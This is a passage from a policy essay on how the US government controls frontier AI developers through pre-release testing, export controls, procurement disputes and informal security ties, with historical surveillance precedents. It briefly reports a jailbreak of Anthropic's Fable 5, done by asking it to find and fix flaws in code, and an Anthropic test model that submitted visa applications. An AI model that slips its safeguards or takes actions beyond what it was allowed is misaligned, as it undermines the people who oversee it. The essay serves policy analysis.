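No federal statute lets officials examine a frontier model before its release, so they have relied on companies to volunteer, and most of the leading American developers have. But in June 2026, three days after Anthropic launched its newest models, a letter from the Commerce Department led the company to withdraw them from every customer. This is the best evidence so far of how much control a government can exert over an AI developer without owning a stake in it.

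### What companies hand over

The main American tester, CAISI, began under the Biden administration as the AI Safety Institute, and the Trump administration renamed it in 2025. CAISI announced its first agreements, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024, according to MeriTalk's *CAISI Enters Security Testing Agreements With Google, Microsoft, and xAI*. It later renegotiated both agreements to fit the new administration's priorities, and on 5 May 2026 it added Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI. Meta was not among the companies named.

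Developers give CAISI access to models before public release. They often supply a version with reduced or no safeguards, according to *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*, an announcement from NIST, CAISI's parent agency. Testing without safeguards measures what a model can do. A model that refuses to write malware may still be able to write it, and someone who stole the weights could remove the refusals. Evaluators can also attack the normal version to test its safeguards.

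The tests focus on dangers to national security. In late 2024, the American institute and its British counterpart jointly tested Anthropic's upgraded Claude 3.5 Sonnet and OpenAI's o1 before release. The institutes looked at biology, cyberattacks and software development, and published reports on both models. Many other results stay private. CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations by May 2026, including some of models that were still unreleased. Experts from other agencies can take part, and they give feedback through the interagency TRAINS Taskforce. The agreements also allow testing in classified facilities, where officials can use secret knowledge of weapons or foreign hackers that they could not share with a company.

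The UK AI Security Institute, a research body inside the British government, has no legal power to demand access to a model either. Companies let it test models early anyway, and Anthropic named it as one of the organizations that tried to break Fable 5's safeguards before launch.

Companies have good reason to volunteer, since the testing gives them free, expert help finding security flaws. In 2025 CAISI found two flaws in ChatGPT Agent, an OpenAI product that operates a computer for its user. Together they could have let an attacker take over the user's session, and OpenAI said it fixed them within one business day. Voluntary testing also gives developers an argument against compulsory testing.

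But CAISI can't delay a release under these agreements. NIST describes their purpose as information-sharing and "voluntary product improvements", so a company that disliked the findings could still release the model.

### Why Mythos Preview changed policy

In April 2026 Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, which it offered only to selected organizations because the model was so good at finding and exploiting software flaws. The Trump administration had spent more than a year removing restrictions on AI developers, but within two months of the announcement it was asking for early access to similar models.

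A model's hacking ability is easier to demonstrate than most of the dangers that AI laws address. A tester can show an official a working attack on a real program, but can't safely prove that a model helps with a biological weapon. The House Republican Policy Committee's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) describes models that can find unknown vulnerabilities, write working exploits and carry out complex operations with little human help. Officials feared for banks, hospitals and energy networks, according to Insurance Journal's *US to Launch AI and Cybersecurity Coordination Group, White House Says* (2026).

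Defenders can use the same model to find and repair those flaws, so it matters who gets it first. If the companies that write hospital software have it a month before criminals do, its release might leave hospitals safer. But if everyone gets it on the same day, attackers only have to exploit a flaw before a hospital's overworked IT staff can fix it. This gave the government a reason to want a say in when a model was released and which customers got it first, and CAISI's agreements did not provide that.

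### The order of 2 June

President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June. The text, in the Federal Register's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), gave the Treasury, the National Security Agency (NSA) and the agency that protects civilian networks 60 days to design a voluntary scheme. The NSA is the intelligence agency that intercepts foreign communications and breaks codes. The scheme has four steps:

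1. Agencies build a classified benchmark of AI models' hacking abilities and set a threshold on it.
2. A developer can ask whether a model it is working on meets the threshold. The NSA's director decides, after consulting other officials. A model that meets it is a "covered frontier model".
3. The developer can give the government access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners".
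4. The developer and the government choose those partners together, so that they can start strengthening critical infrastructure early.

Suppose the NSA decides that the next model from Tamarack, the invented company, is covered. If government access starts on 1 March 2027 and runs for the full 30 days, trusted partners could have the model on 31 March. The order doesn't specify how long the partners' head start lasts, so the public might have to wait until May or later. The order's wording allows this longer wait, although Breaking Defense (2026) describes the 30 days as a period before publication.

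Keeping the benchmark secret makes sense because a public test of hacking ability would be a guide for attackers, and developers could train their models to score just below the threshold. But secrecy also means that a company can't work out for itself whether a model is covered, and outsiders can't check whether officials apply the threshold evenly. The benchmark also measures only hacking, so a model that was dangerous for other reasons could fall outside the scheme. An AGI would probably be covered, since it would almost certainly be a capable hacker.

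The signed text was nearly identical to a draft that Politico published on 22 May, according to *White House Releases Executive Order on AI* (Pompilio, 2026). One notable difference was that the May draft had allowed the government up to 90 days of access, according to *Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security Executive Order* (BGR, 2026), while some in the industry had pushed for 14. The other was that the signed order added the commerce secretary to the officials to be consulted. CAISI belongs to the Commerce Department, so the body that already had agreements with the companies became at most an adviser, while an intelligence agency makes the main decision.

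A clause intended to reassure the industry provides that nothing in the order's section on frontier models authorizes mandatory licensing, preclearance or permits. The clause protects companies less than it seems to, because it applies only to that section, and elsewhere the order leaves agencies' existing legal powers untouched. The order creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. Ten days after Trump signed the order, the Commerce Department used a separate power to require a license for two models.

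The White House said it finished the framework by the 1 August deadline but did not publish it. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google had commented on a draft, according to tportal's *Bijela kuća dovršila okvir za nadzor najnaprednijeg AI-ja*, which relays a report by Axios. Yet those companies and Meta had not seen the details when officials invited them to a briefing on 4 August, according to Semafor's *White House silent on public release of its AI framework*. Presumably the final version differed from the draft, or only a few people at each company had seen the draft. Semafor expected the framework to resemble the testing already under way, and noted that companies left out of the briefing might have to decide whether to join without knowing the terms. An official told Axios that the White House would not necessarily release a document just because it was unclassified. The framework was still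 unpublished on 10 September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*.

### The withdrawal of Fable 5

Anthropic released Fable 5 and Mythos 5 on 9 June, a week after the order and nearly eight weeks before the framework was due. Fable 5, the version for the general public, had strict safeguards against use for hacking.

Anthropic received the government's letter at 5:21 p.m. Eastern time on Friday 12 June. According to the company's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), published the same day, the letter was an export-control directive to cut off every foreign national's access to both models, including foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. The company had no quick way to separate foreign users from Americans, so it disabled both models for everyone. Its other models stayed available.

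Export controls can apply inside the United States under a long-standing rule on "deemed exports", which treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner in the country as an export to that person's home country. Officials have mostly applied the rule to things like chip designs and laboratory equipment. The law firm Greenberg Traurig's note *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the directive an escalation and advises developers to consider whether they need to check their users' nationality.

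The letter did not explain the security concern in detail. Anthropic believed someone had shown the government a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safeguards. The method was apparently to ask Fable 5 to read a particular body of code and fix any flaws in it. Anthropic reviewed a demonstration and said it had found a few minor vulnerabilities, all already known. Other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find them without a jailbreak. More generally, the US government was worried that military intelligence services in China, Russia and elsewhere could misuse advanced models, according to The Straits Times' *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable, Mythos AI models*, a Reuters report.

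Anthropic based its defense on the difference between narrow jailbreaks, which get a little forbidden help in particular circumstances, and universal ones, which unlock a wide range of abilities. Before launch, the US government, the British institute, private testers and Anthropic's own staff had together spent thousands of hours attacking Fable 5's safeguards, and nobody had found a universal jailbreak. The company said that every model on the market was open to narrow ones, and argued that if one of those justified a recall, no frontier developer could release anything. It still complied with the directive, and repeated its view that the government should be able to block unsafe models through a fair and transparent statutory process.

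Nearly all the public detail comes from Anthropic, which had an interest in making the jailbreak look trivial. The government may have had evidence it couldn't share, or may have feared that a narrow jailbreak was the first sign of a broad one. Anthropic expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak. But if GPT-5.5 could do the same things, the directive denied foreign spies very little. It was also a strange remedy for a jailbreak, since an American criminal could use one just as well as a foreigner.

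Talks took a little over two weeks. On 26 June the government let Anthropic offer Mythos 5 to some "trusted" American organizations, and on 30 June it lifted the controls on both models. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote to Anthropic that it no longer needed a license to export either model. His letter, which Reuters saw, also listed the company's commitments. Anthropic would look for security risks in the models, address them, and tell the government about malicious activity. It would also work with officials on standards and releases "for Mythos, Fable and future models". That last promise could matter most, because it extends to future models and has no publicly known end date.

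OpenAI faced a milder restriction in the same weeks. At the government's request, it delayed the full public launch of GPT-5.6 Sol and limited the model to a small group of vetted partners. Sam Altman wrote that extensive safety testing was "not a bad idea", but added, "I just don't like the idea of the government picking the customers." A few weeks earlier, the White House had promised in its fact sheet on the June order, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), that the administration was "not in the business of picking winners and losers". Early access to a model that finds security flaws is valuable to a bank or a software company, so whoever chooses the first customers is picking winners to some extent, even with good intentions.

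### Control without a takeover

The Fable case is encouraging for anyone who expects private ownership to last, because a government with this much power over a company has less reason to buy it. The Commerce Department sent a letter, and Anthropic took the model off the market within hours while disagreeing publicly. Officials did not need to buy shares, ask Congress for a new law or invoke the Defense Production Act. Truman, by contrast, had to seize the steel mills, and he lost in court.

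A company would also struggle to win a lawsuit over such a letter. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts most export-control decisions from the usual public-notice requirements and the usual kind of court review. A company could still argue that an order was unconstitutional, but it would have trouble getting a judge to decide whether the evidence of a jailbreak was sound.

Export controls are much weaker against a model that a company uses only internally. A developer could train an AGI and let only its American staff use it to build the next one. The directive did affect research at Anthropic, because it barred foreign employees from using the company's best models. Frontier developers employ many foreigners, so such a restriction would slow a project but not stop it. If officials were frightened by a company's internal work, they would have to find another power, and the case gives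 little indication of which one they would choose.

The directive also could do nothing about theft of the weights, and it gave the armed forces nothing. It addressed two of the four things governments want from frontier AI: keeping the technology from rivals and preventing a disaster.

### Dean Ball's critique

Dean Ball, who worked on AI policy in the Trump White House in 2025, argued that a voluntary scheme had turned into an approval regime without published rules. Lutnick's wording supports this. When the controls ended, he wrote that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", according to CNA's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic's Fable, Mythos AI models*. Giving approval is the role of a licensing authority, which the June order had disclaimed any authority to create.

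The five features that determine the strength of a blocking power show how little anyone outside the government knew about this one.

| | Scheme in the June order | Fable 5 directive |
|---|---|---|
| Trigger | A classified threshold for hacking ability | A reported jailbreak, on Anthropic's account |
| Test | A classified benchmark | None published |
| Decision-maker | The NSA's director | The Commerce Department |
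| Duration | Up to 30 days before trusted partners get the model | 18 days, with no published limit |
| Appeal | None | Very limited |

But an approval regime would normally cover every comparable model, and the public evidence here concerns only a few models from two companies. The government asked OpenAI to delay but did not order it to. One could reasonably see the government's actions in June as clumsy improvisation by officials who had no proper procedure yet, since the framework was still weeks away.

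But participation is truly voluntary only if a company that refuses loses nothing except the benefits of taking part. No developer could be confident of that after 12 June, when Anthropic lost its best product overnight. Anthropic had let government testers examine Fable 5 before its launch, and that didn't protect it. Perhaps the testers missed the jailbreak, or knew of it and thought it harmless while another part of the government disagreed. Lutnick wrote in his post of ensuring "alignment across the US Government", which suggests some disagreement. In either case, companies have less reason to bring their models to CAISI if a good result there doesn't count elsewhere.

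Ball's criticism matters to the forecast because the forecast requires companies to answer to general rules. The Fable directive was an order to one company about two models, and it ended with promises that bind only that company. It did not change the ownership of Anthropic, which sold shares to the public five months later. If the government handled every important model this way, private ownership would survive but regulation would no longer be at arm's length. A statute with published criteria and a right of appeal, like the proposals in Congress, would give officials more formal power but would probably be closer to the forecast than a voluntary scheme run like this.

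### The White House Accord

By September the administration was emphasizing self-regulation again. On 29 September Trump and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the term that he prefers to artificial intelligence. The signatories were Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI's parent, SpaceX. It fits on one page, according to Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026), and commits each company to four layers of control:

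- internal controls that monitor models during training and use for cyber, biological and chemical dangers, and stop them from hacking or getting into systems where they shouldn't be;
- an internal team that checks those controls and fixes problems;
- an independent external auditor;
- a committee of the board that reviews how well the company is complying.

None of this is legally enforceable, and Trump has called the accord only "morally binding". Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* reported that the White House was considering whether to give it legal force. There may already be an indirect way to enforce it, because the Federal Trade Commission could bring a claim of deceptive business practices against a company that publicly promised an audit and never had one. The commission's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, helps lead the president's new AI task force. The accord is also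 only one page long, and it leaves so much open that a company could keep most of the promises in it with very little effort.

### Clayton's task force

Trump announced that task force, the Super Intelligence Force, on 4 October. Its chairman is Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. Clayton is a former Wall Street lawyer who ran the Securities and Exchange Commission in Trump's first term. He has no background in the technology industry, according to ETV Bharat's *US Intelligence Chief Jay Clayton To Head Trump's New 'Super Intelligence Force'* (2026). The vice chairs are Ferguson, defense undersecretary Emil Michael and Scott Kupor, the government's personnel chief.

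The group adopted its charter at its first official meeting on 15 October, which gave it 120 days to report, according to Gold (2026), in *White House’s AI task force gets to work*. The report is therefore due around 12 February 2027. The group also asked the president's science advisers to study three risks: cybersecurity and critical infrastructure, biosecurity and dual-use applications, and control of the models. The members did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account cited by Stan (2026), in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*.

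They did warn companies that they would not tolerate "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility". Stan reports that the group's first case involved an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. Michael is building a system for developers to report breaches, hacks and jailbreaks early. According to Hindustan Times' *Trump launches 'Super Intelligence Force'*, the charter also raises the question of whether the law should require such reports. Such a federal requirement would inform officials with national security powers of incidents, which the state laws don't reliably do.

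The Justice Department set up its own task force on 13 October to support Clayton's. Prosecutors should, on request, tell the department's task force about AI-related investigations before bringing charges or settling, according to ExecutiveGov's *DOJ Stands Up Task Force to Counter AI Misuse*. The task force also plans to press companies to keep internal safeguards over how their systems behave.

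On 3 December administration officials met the six signatories and set the accord's first deadlines, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*. By 31 December 2026 each company is to form its internal team, hire its auditor and announce a process for its internal controls. By 31 January 2027 it should have minimum standards for those controls, and it "will aim to" have its board committee meet. If the companies meet these deadlines, they will have outside auditors a year before Illinois requires them. Unlike the accord, Illinois can fine a company that doesn't comply.

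Clayton has cited risk management at the Securities and Exchange Commission and the Federal Reserve as models for AI, but the two would lead to quite different relationships with the companies. The commission relies mostly on disclosure and outside auditors, which fits the forecast well. The Federal Reserve's examiners judge a bank's managers and can work inside the largest banks year-round. Representative Lori Trahan, a sponsor of the FRONTIER Act, complains that the task force has no durable strategy backed by Congress. Without a statute, the next president could abolish the task force or appoint a much more aggressive chairman, who could use the export-control powers that the Commerce Department used in June.

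## Government contracts and informal ties to security agencies

As a customer, a government can set conditions that it has never imposed by law. No statute requires AI developers to let the armed forces use their models for every lawful purpose, but in January 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered his department to require this in all its AI contracts. Anthropic refused, and the resulting dispute is the best evidence so far of what happens when a frontier developer turns down its own government.

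### How buying becomes leverage

Contract conditions can spread beyond the original deal. Contractors have to pass many clauses on to their subcontractors, so a condition can reach a developer that has never signed a federal contract. It can also affect ordinary customers. In July 2025, for example, President Trump ordered agencies to buy only language models that met his administration's standards of truthfulness and ideological neutrality. A developer could train a separate model for the government, but it might find it cheaper to adjust the one it sells to everyone, as software companies did with weak encryption in the 1990s.

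An AI company can sometimes offer the government a separate version of its models. Since March 2025 the military has used Claude Gov, a set of Anthropic models for national security work. The usage policy for the military allowed activities that the commercial policy did not, including offensive cyber operations, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026).

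The contracts are small. In July 2025 the Pentagon awarded Anthropic an agreement worth up to $200 million over two years, an average of at most $100 million a year. Anthropic put its annualized revenue at $14 billion in February 2026, so the agreement was worth at most about 0.7% of that. eWeek's *Anthropic vs Washington* (2026) lists similar awards to OpenAI, Google and xAI. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had revenue of about $350 billion in 2024, and $200 million is less than 0.1% of that.

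Anthropic earns much more from companies that buy Claude and also work for the Pentagon than from the contract itself. It told the district court that its 2026 revenue could fall by "multiple billions of dollars" if the government made those companies choose between Claude and Pentagon work. Even a loss of $2 billion would be 20 times the yearly value of the contract. The government's leverage therefore comes mainly from its power over other companies' purchases.

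### The dispute with Anthropic

In the fall of 2025 the Pentagon wanted to put Claude on GenAI.mil, its AI platform, and told Anthropic to drop all its restrictions and permit "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of them but kept its bans on lethal autonomous warfare and the mass surveillance of Americans. These two bans existed only in the contract, because Anthropic had no technical means of enforcing them and couldn't see how the military used Claude.

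Anthropic's main argument was that Claude was not yet reliable enough to be trusted with lethal decisions, as Amodei wrote to Emil Michael, the defense undersecretary who handled the talks. Amodei also thought AI enabled kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. He offered to help the Pentagon switch to another supplier if it preferred one.

The Pentagon's main argument was that it already had to obey the law, and that a company shouldn't have the authority to add further limits or object in the middle of an operation. Michael said Anthropic's leaders had told him in December that the department would have to call the company in real time to get an exception. Joel Thayer of the America First Policy Institute, a think tank, supports the government on this point in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling* (Thayer, 2026), arguing that a supplier creates operational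 uncertainty when it keeps control over lawful military uses of a critical product.

eWeek traces the breakdown to the January 2026 raid that captured Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in which American special forces used Claude. The court record suggests that the raid was at most part of the cause, since Amodei and Michael had been exchanging emails about the restrictions since early December. An Anthropic executive did question Claude's use in an operation that the court does not name, but Amodei told the department that the company had no objection to it.

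On 24 February Hegseth met Amodei, praised Claude's "exquisite capabilities" and gave Anthropic until 5 p.m. on 27 February to accept all lawful uses. If it refused, he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label meant for suppliers that might sabotage military systems, or he might use the Defense Production Act to force it to supply Claude without restrictions. These threats contradicted each other, because the first implied that Claude was too dangerous to use and the second that it was essential.

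Amodei publicly refused on 26 February. The next day, more than an hour before the deadline, Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, with a six-month phase-out for the Pentagon and some others. Hegseth then announced the designation and barred every military contractor from any commercial activity with Anthropic, even if unrelated to defense. OpenAI announced its own deal with the Pentagon the same day.

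The formal paperwork came afterwards. On 2 March, the next business day, Michael wrote a four-page memo containing the government's whole justification. He warned that Anthropic might disable or alter Claude during a war, and complained about its "increasingly hostile manner through the press". Hegseth signed the designation on 3 March. The next day Michael emailed Amodei that they were "very close" to a deal, which is hard to reconcile with a sincere fear of sabotage.

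### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two statutes, so Anthropic had to sue in two courts. It filed both cases on 9 March.

In California, Judge Rita Lin blocked the measures on 26 March. She wrote that if officials were worried about the chain of command, the department "could just stop using Claude", according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool*. Michael called the decision "a disgrace" and claimed it contained dozens of factual errors.

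On 27 August, Lin ruled for Anthropic on most of its claims. The statute in her case defines a supply-chain risk as the risk that an "adversary" will sabotage or subvert a system. By then the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings are opaque, and it no longer relied on the claim that Anthropic could access Claude after delivery. It still argued that it couldn't trust Anthropic, largely because of the company's public criticism. Lin concluded that officials had punished Anthropic for its speech, in violation of the First Amendment. She also found that they had given the company no chance to respond beforehand, and that the statute didn't allow Hegseth to ban contractors' unrelated business with it.

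The other case, which concerned the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018, went directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, the D.C. Circuit. On 8 April three judges declined to suspend the designation while they considered the case. The Volokh Conspiracy's *D.C. Circuit Declines to Stay Department of War's "Supply-Chain Risk" Designation* (2026) reproduces part of their order. The United States was at war with Iran, and the judges gave more weight to the military's choice of supplier than to one company's financial losses, as the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* recounts.

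On 25 September the same judges upheld the designation by two votes to one. The 2018 act covers the risk that someone may sabotage a product, maliciously add unwanted functions, extract data "or otherwise manipulate" it. Anthropic argued that manipulation, like the other items on the list, had to be malicious. The majority disagreed, finding it enough that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory change it through updates, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The court also cited times when Claude had refused government requests. One agency had been using the ordinary commercial version, and Anthropic had fixed the problem. Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought the act required malice, according to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

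The two rulings are compatible because the statutes are worded differently. But the courts disagreed about why Hegseth acted. Lin thought he was punishing Anthropic for its public criticism, while the D.C. Circuit thought he was responding to failed contract talks. If Lin is right, a company that quietly refuses the Pentagon's terms should be fairly safe, but if the D.C. Circuit is right, refusing can be enough to get it excluded.

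On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Varona, 2026, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). A week later, 17 former national security officials supported the request, writing that the Pentagon had decided first and supplied its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The administration opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raised no broad legal question (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*).

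In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) expects a full-court rehearing, which is rare, because the full court has reversed three major pro-executive panel rulings since 2018. The rehearing request still appeared to be pending in early December 2026. Until the court acts, the Pentagon can exclude Claude from its contracts and tell contractors to stop using it in their work for the department. Lin's ruling blocks Hegseth's broader ban on any business with Anthropic.

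### How free a supplier is to refuse

Anthropic refused the Pentagon and kept its owners and its two restrictions. The government issued no Defense Production Act order, and the company's stock market value approached $2 trillion in November. This is good evidence that a developer with large civilian sales can turn down the Pentagon, though a startup that depended on military contracts probably couldn't have held out for a month.

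The full consequences of refusing are unknown because Lin suspended the measures after four weeks. By then, more than a hundred business customers had told Anthropic they were worried about the designation. One partner switched to a competing model for its work with the Food and Drug Administration, which is unrelated to weapons. Cautious customers can leave a company long before a court decides whether the government's order was lawful.

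The government didn't cut ties with Anthropic completely either. The Pentagon used Claude in the Iran war even after the talks collapsed, according to a CNBC report cited in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). Michael told CNBC on 20 November that the department no longer used it for "war activities". He still called Anthropic a supply-chain risk and complained that its terms ruled out battlefield management and weapons development. Those limits are much broader than the two restrictions in the court record, and it is unclear whether the terms had changed or he was describing them loosely. He gave the interview a day after Anthropic's shares began trading, when their price was already falling. A listed company has to consider how investors will react to an official's remarks as well as what the official can legally do.

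The Pentagon has a reasonable case for choosing another supplier. A commander planning an operation needs to know that the software will work, and elected governments, rather than companies, should decide how to fight wars. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could buy from whomever it liked. But its case for switching suppliers doesn't justify a penalty that affects the company's dealings with other customers.

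The D.C. Circuit's reasoning could also apply far beyond AI. Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer asks whether a cloud company would become a supply-chain risk by warning that it will cut off service if the government doesn't pay its bills. The former officials worry that developers will stop adding safeguards if any safeguard the Pentagon dislikes can lead to a designation. That would seriously harm safety, even without a law against safeguards.

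Hegseth's January rule and the designation have different implications for the forecast. The rule sets a general condition for all suppliers, which a company can decline by giving up the business, while the designation was an order about one company. If the appeals ruling stands, officials will have a lawful way to pressure individual developers with almost no burden on the government.

### Informal ties

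Contracts leave documents that a court can examine. Companies and security agencies also cooperate informally, which leaves fewer records and can give officials much of what formal control would. The table shows what each side gets.

| Tie | What the state gains | What the company gains |
|---|---|---|
| Staff with security clearances | People it can share secrets with, and a say in who does sensitive work | Access to classified contracts |
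| Former officials as directors or employees | Contacts who understand its worries | Advice on how agencies make decisions |
| Threat briefings | Better security at the company without a new rule | Warnings about spies it could not detect alone |
| Shared security work | Repairs to critical software, and early knowledge of what models can do | Goodwill, and proof that its model helps defenders |
| Access to unreleased models | Time to prepare, and tools for its own operations | Expert testing and fewer surprises at launch |
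| Personal contact with the White House | Fast action without legal procedure | A hearing before officials decide |

Security clearances take time to get but are valuable to both the government and AI companies. The Pentagon vetted Anthropic for 18 months before granting it a Top Secret facility clearance. Officials can also withdraw clearances, which would seriously hurt a company with many cleared researchers.

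Former officials who join an AI company's board may share their old agencies' view of what is dangerous, which could influence the company without any instructions from the government. Paul Nakasone, who ran the NSA until early 2024, joined OpenAI's board that June. He can explain to the other directors how a foreign intelligence service might steal model weights, which is useful whatever the government wants. Outsiders cannot tell how much the views such directors share with their old agencies affect a decision, and it would be wrong to assume that they take orders from those agencies.

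Anthropic and government agencies kept working together on security even while the company was in court with the Pentagon and part of the government was treating it as a security risk. Before offering Mythos Preview, its most powerful model, outside the company in April, Anthropic briefed senior officials at several agencies. It later gave government partners access and helped to secure critical software at no cost to its national security customers. News reports cited by the district court said that NASA and the NSA had begun using the model. According to The Cairo Review, reports in June said that the NSA was using Mythos to look for weaknesses in Chinese networks. The Cairo Review presumed that the purpose was future attacks.

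The Cairo Review also reports that several AI executives now believe officials expect early access to advanced models and constant consultation about major launches. No statute requires either. If every executive believes that refusing would be unwise, the expectation works much like a rule, but it is unwritten and companies can't appeal it.

The withdrawal of Fable 5 shows how much informal contact with officials can matter. According to eWeek, Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, called the treasury secretary to report that Amazon researchers had got around the model's safeguards. The White House asked the NSA to check, and the NSA agreed that this was possible. At about 1 p.m. on 12 June, the White House called Anthropic and demanded that it disable the models within roughly an hour and a half. The formal letter arrived more than four hours after the call. Amazon was Anthropic's main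 cloud provider and one of its largest shareholders, but it got officials' attention without having a vote at Anthropic or an official role in regulating it.

### Project SHAMROCK and PRISM

Communications companies have long cooperated quietly with American intelligence. During the Second World War, military censors could read international telegrams. In August 1945 Army officers asked the three main companies that carried them, RCA, ITT and Western Union, to keep supplying copies in peacetime. The companies' lawyers advised that this would probably be illegal, but the executives agreed after asking for protection from prosecution.

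In 1947 the defense secretary, James Forrestal, assured the companies that the Truman administration would protect them, but he couldn't speak for later administrations. They asked his successor for the same assurance in 1949. There was no statute or court order. The companies apparently cooperated out of patriotism and without pay, though they also kept on good terms with the government.

After the NSA was created in 1952, it took over the operation, code-named SHAMROCK. Computers later made it much easier to search the telegrams for particular names. By the early 1970s NSA analysts were selecting about 150,000 messages a month to read. Few people at the companies or the agency knew about the operation, which helped it last almost 30 years. It ended in May 1975, while a Senate committee under Frank Church was investigating the intelligence agencies. Three years later Congress passed the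 Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act, which created a secret court to approve much of this kind of surveillance.

Under PRISM, which began in 2007, the NSA collected emails, chats and files of foreign targets from American internet companies. Microsoft joined first, followed by Yahoo, Google, Facebook and others, and then by Apple in 2012. The program was as secret as SHAMROCK, but it was compulsory. The government sent the companies binding directives, first under a 2007 law and then under a 2008 one. Yahoo challenged its directive before the secret court, faced the threat of fines of $250,000 a day, and lost. The 2008 law protected companies from lawsuits for complying and required the government to pay them for their help.

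Edward Snowden, a former NSA contractor, revealed PRISM in June 2013. The companies feared losing foreign customers, so they fought for permission to publish how many orders they received, and they encrypted more of their users' data. In 2015 the European Union's top court struck down an agreement on sending personal data to the United States, partly because of American surveillance. But PRISM continued, and Congress renewed the law behind it in 2018 and 2024.

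Exposure ended SHAMROCK, which had no legal basis, but only changed the conditions under which PRISM operated. Given these precedents, if the public learned of a secret arrangement between an AI developer and the NSA, Congress could just as easily write a version of it into law as forbid it.

An AI company might find it harder to keep such a secret for 30 years. Its researchers are opinionated and change employers often, and some employees of OpenAI and Google publicly supported Anthropic, a competitor, in court. But a developer would need only a few engineers to give an agency access to an unreleased model. California's transparency law would do little to protect those engineers if they spoke out, because it covers employees who report safety risks or violations of that law, and secretly helping an intelligence agency might be neither.

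### Whether informal control is still arm's length

Informal cooperation is sometimes the best option. If the NSA learns that foreign hackers are inside a developer's network, it should call the company that day. Publishing the details could warn the hackers. A briefing costs far less than a takeover and doesn't affect shareholders. An executive may also prefer a private conversation to a badly written regulation.

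But these arrangements depend heavily on who holds office. Michael negotiated with Anthropic, wrote the case against it, told its chief executive that a deal was close, and now helps lead the president's AI task force. Trump called Anthropic a "radical left, woke company" in February. White House officials held talks with Amodei in April that Anthropic called "productive and constructive", and in September the company signed an accord with the president. No statute on AI companies changed in those months, so Anthropic could hardly have predicted its treatment from the law. Officials might also let a better-connected company off with a warning when they would issue an order to its competitor.

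Informal influence also makes it hard to judge whether the forecast holds. Suppose officials ask Tamarack, the invented developer used in earlier examples, to delay one training run and give more computing power to another, and Tamarack agrees to this and similar requests for two years. Its investors would still own it, its managers would technically have made every decision, and a court would have no order to review. But the government would be choosing much of Tamarack's research, so the forecast would be false.

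The most important factor is what Tamarack would lose by refusing a government request. If it would lose only the government's business or help, regulation is still at arm's length. If it has to fear losing its clearances, export permissions and other customers, it will probably agree to things that no law requires. The telegraph companies remained private throughout SHAMROCK, and almost none of their shareholders knew what the companies were doing for the government.

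## Controlling chips and data centers instead of companies

Frontier developers depend on chips that other companies mostly make for them. A government that controlled the supply would not need to own, manage or sign a contract with an organization to stop it from training a large model. Researchers call this approach compute governance, after the industry's word for computing power. The United States has used it mainly against China and applies much less of it to developers at home.

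### Why chips are easier to control than ideas

Building an AI model takes data, algorithms, skilled people and computing power. Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024), in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, argue that computing power is the easiest of these to govern, for four reasons:

- It is detectable. A cluster of tens of thousands of chips fills a building the size of several football fields and uses as much electricity as tens of thousands of homes.
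- It is excludable. Whoever holds a chip can keep other people off it, if necessary by unplugging it. A published algorithm can spread indefinitely, and the US government failed when it tried to restrict the RSA encryption algorithm in the 1970s.
- It is quantifiable. Officials can count chips and look up how fast each one is, but they have no such measure for a researcher's talent.
- Few companies make it. When the paper appeared, Nvidia had over 90% of the market for designing data-center AI chips. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactured most of the advanced ones, using machines that only the Dutch company ASML could build.

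Rules for three companies could therefore affect nearly every AI laboratory in the world. But two of the three are foreign, so the US government needs their governments' cooperation or a way to pressure them.

Finding a data center also doesn't show which models it runs. Most large data centers do plenty of work unrelated to AI, and a chip handles only a stream of basic instructions. Officials need the operator to tell them more.

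### A training run of 10^26 operations

Suppose Tamarack, the invented developer, trains a model with 10^26 operations, the threshold in Biden's order and several state laws. Each of its chips can do 10^15 operations a second, but averages 40% of that because it spends time waiting for data and for other chips. The run then takes:

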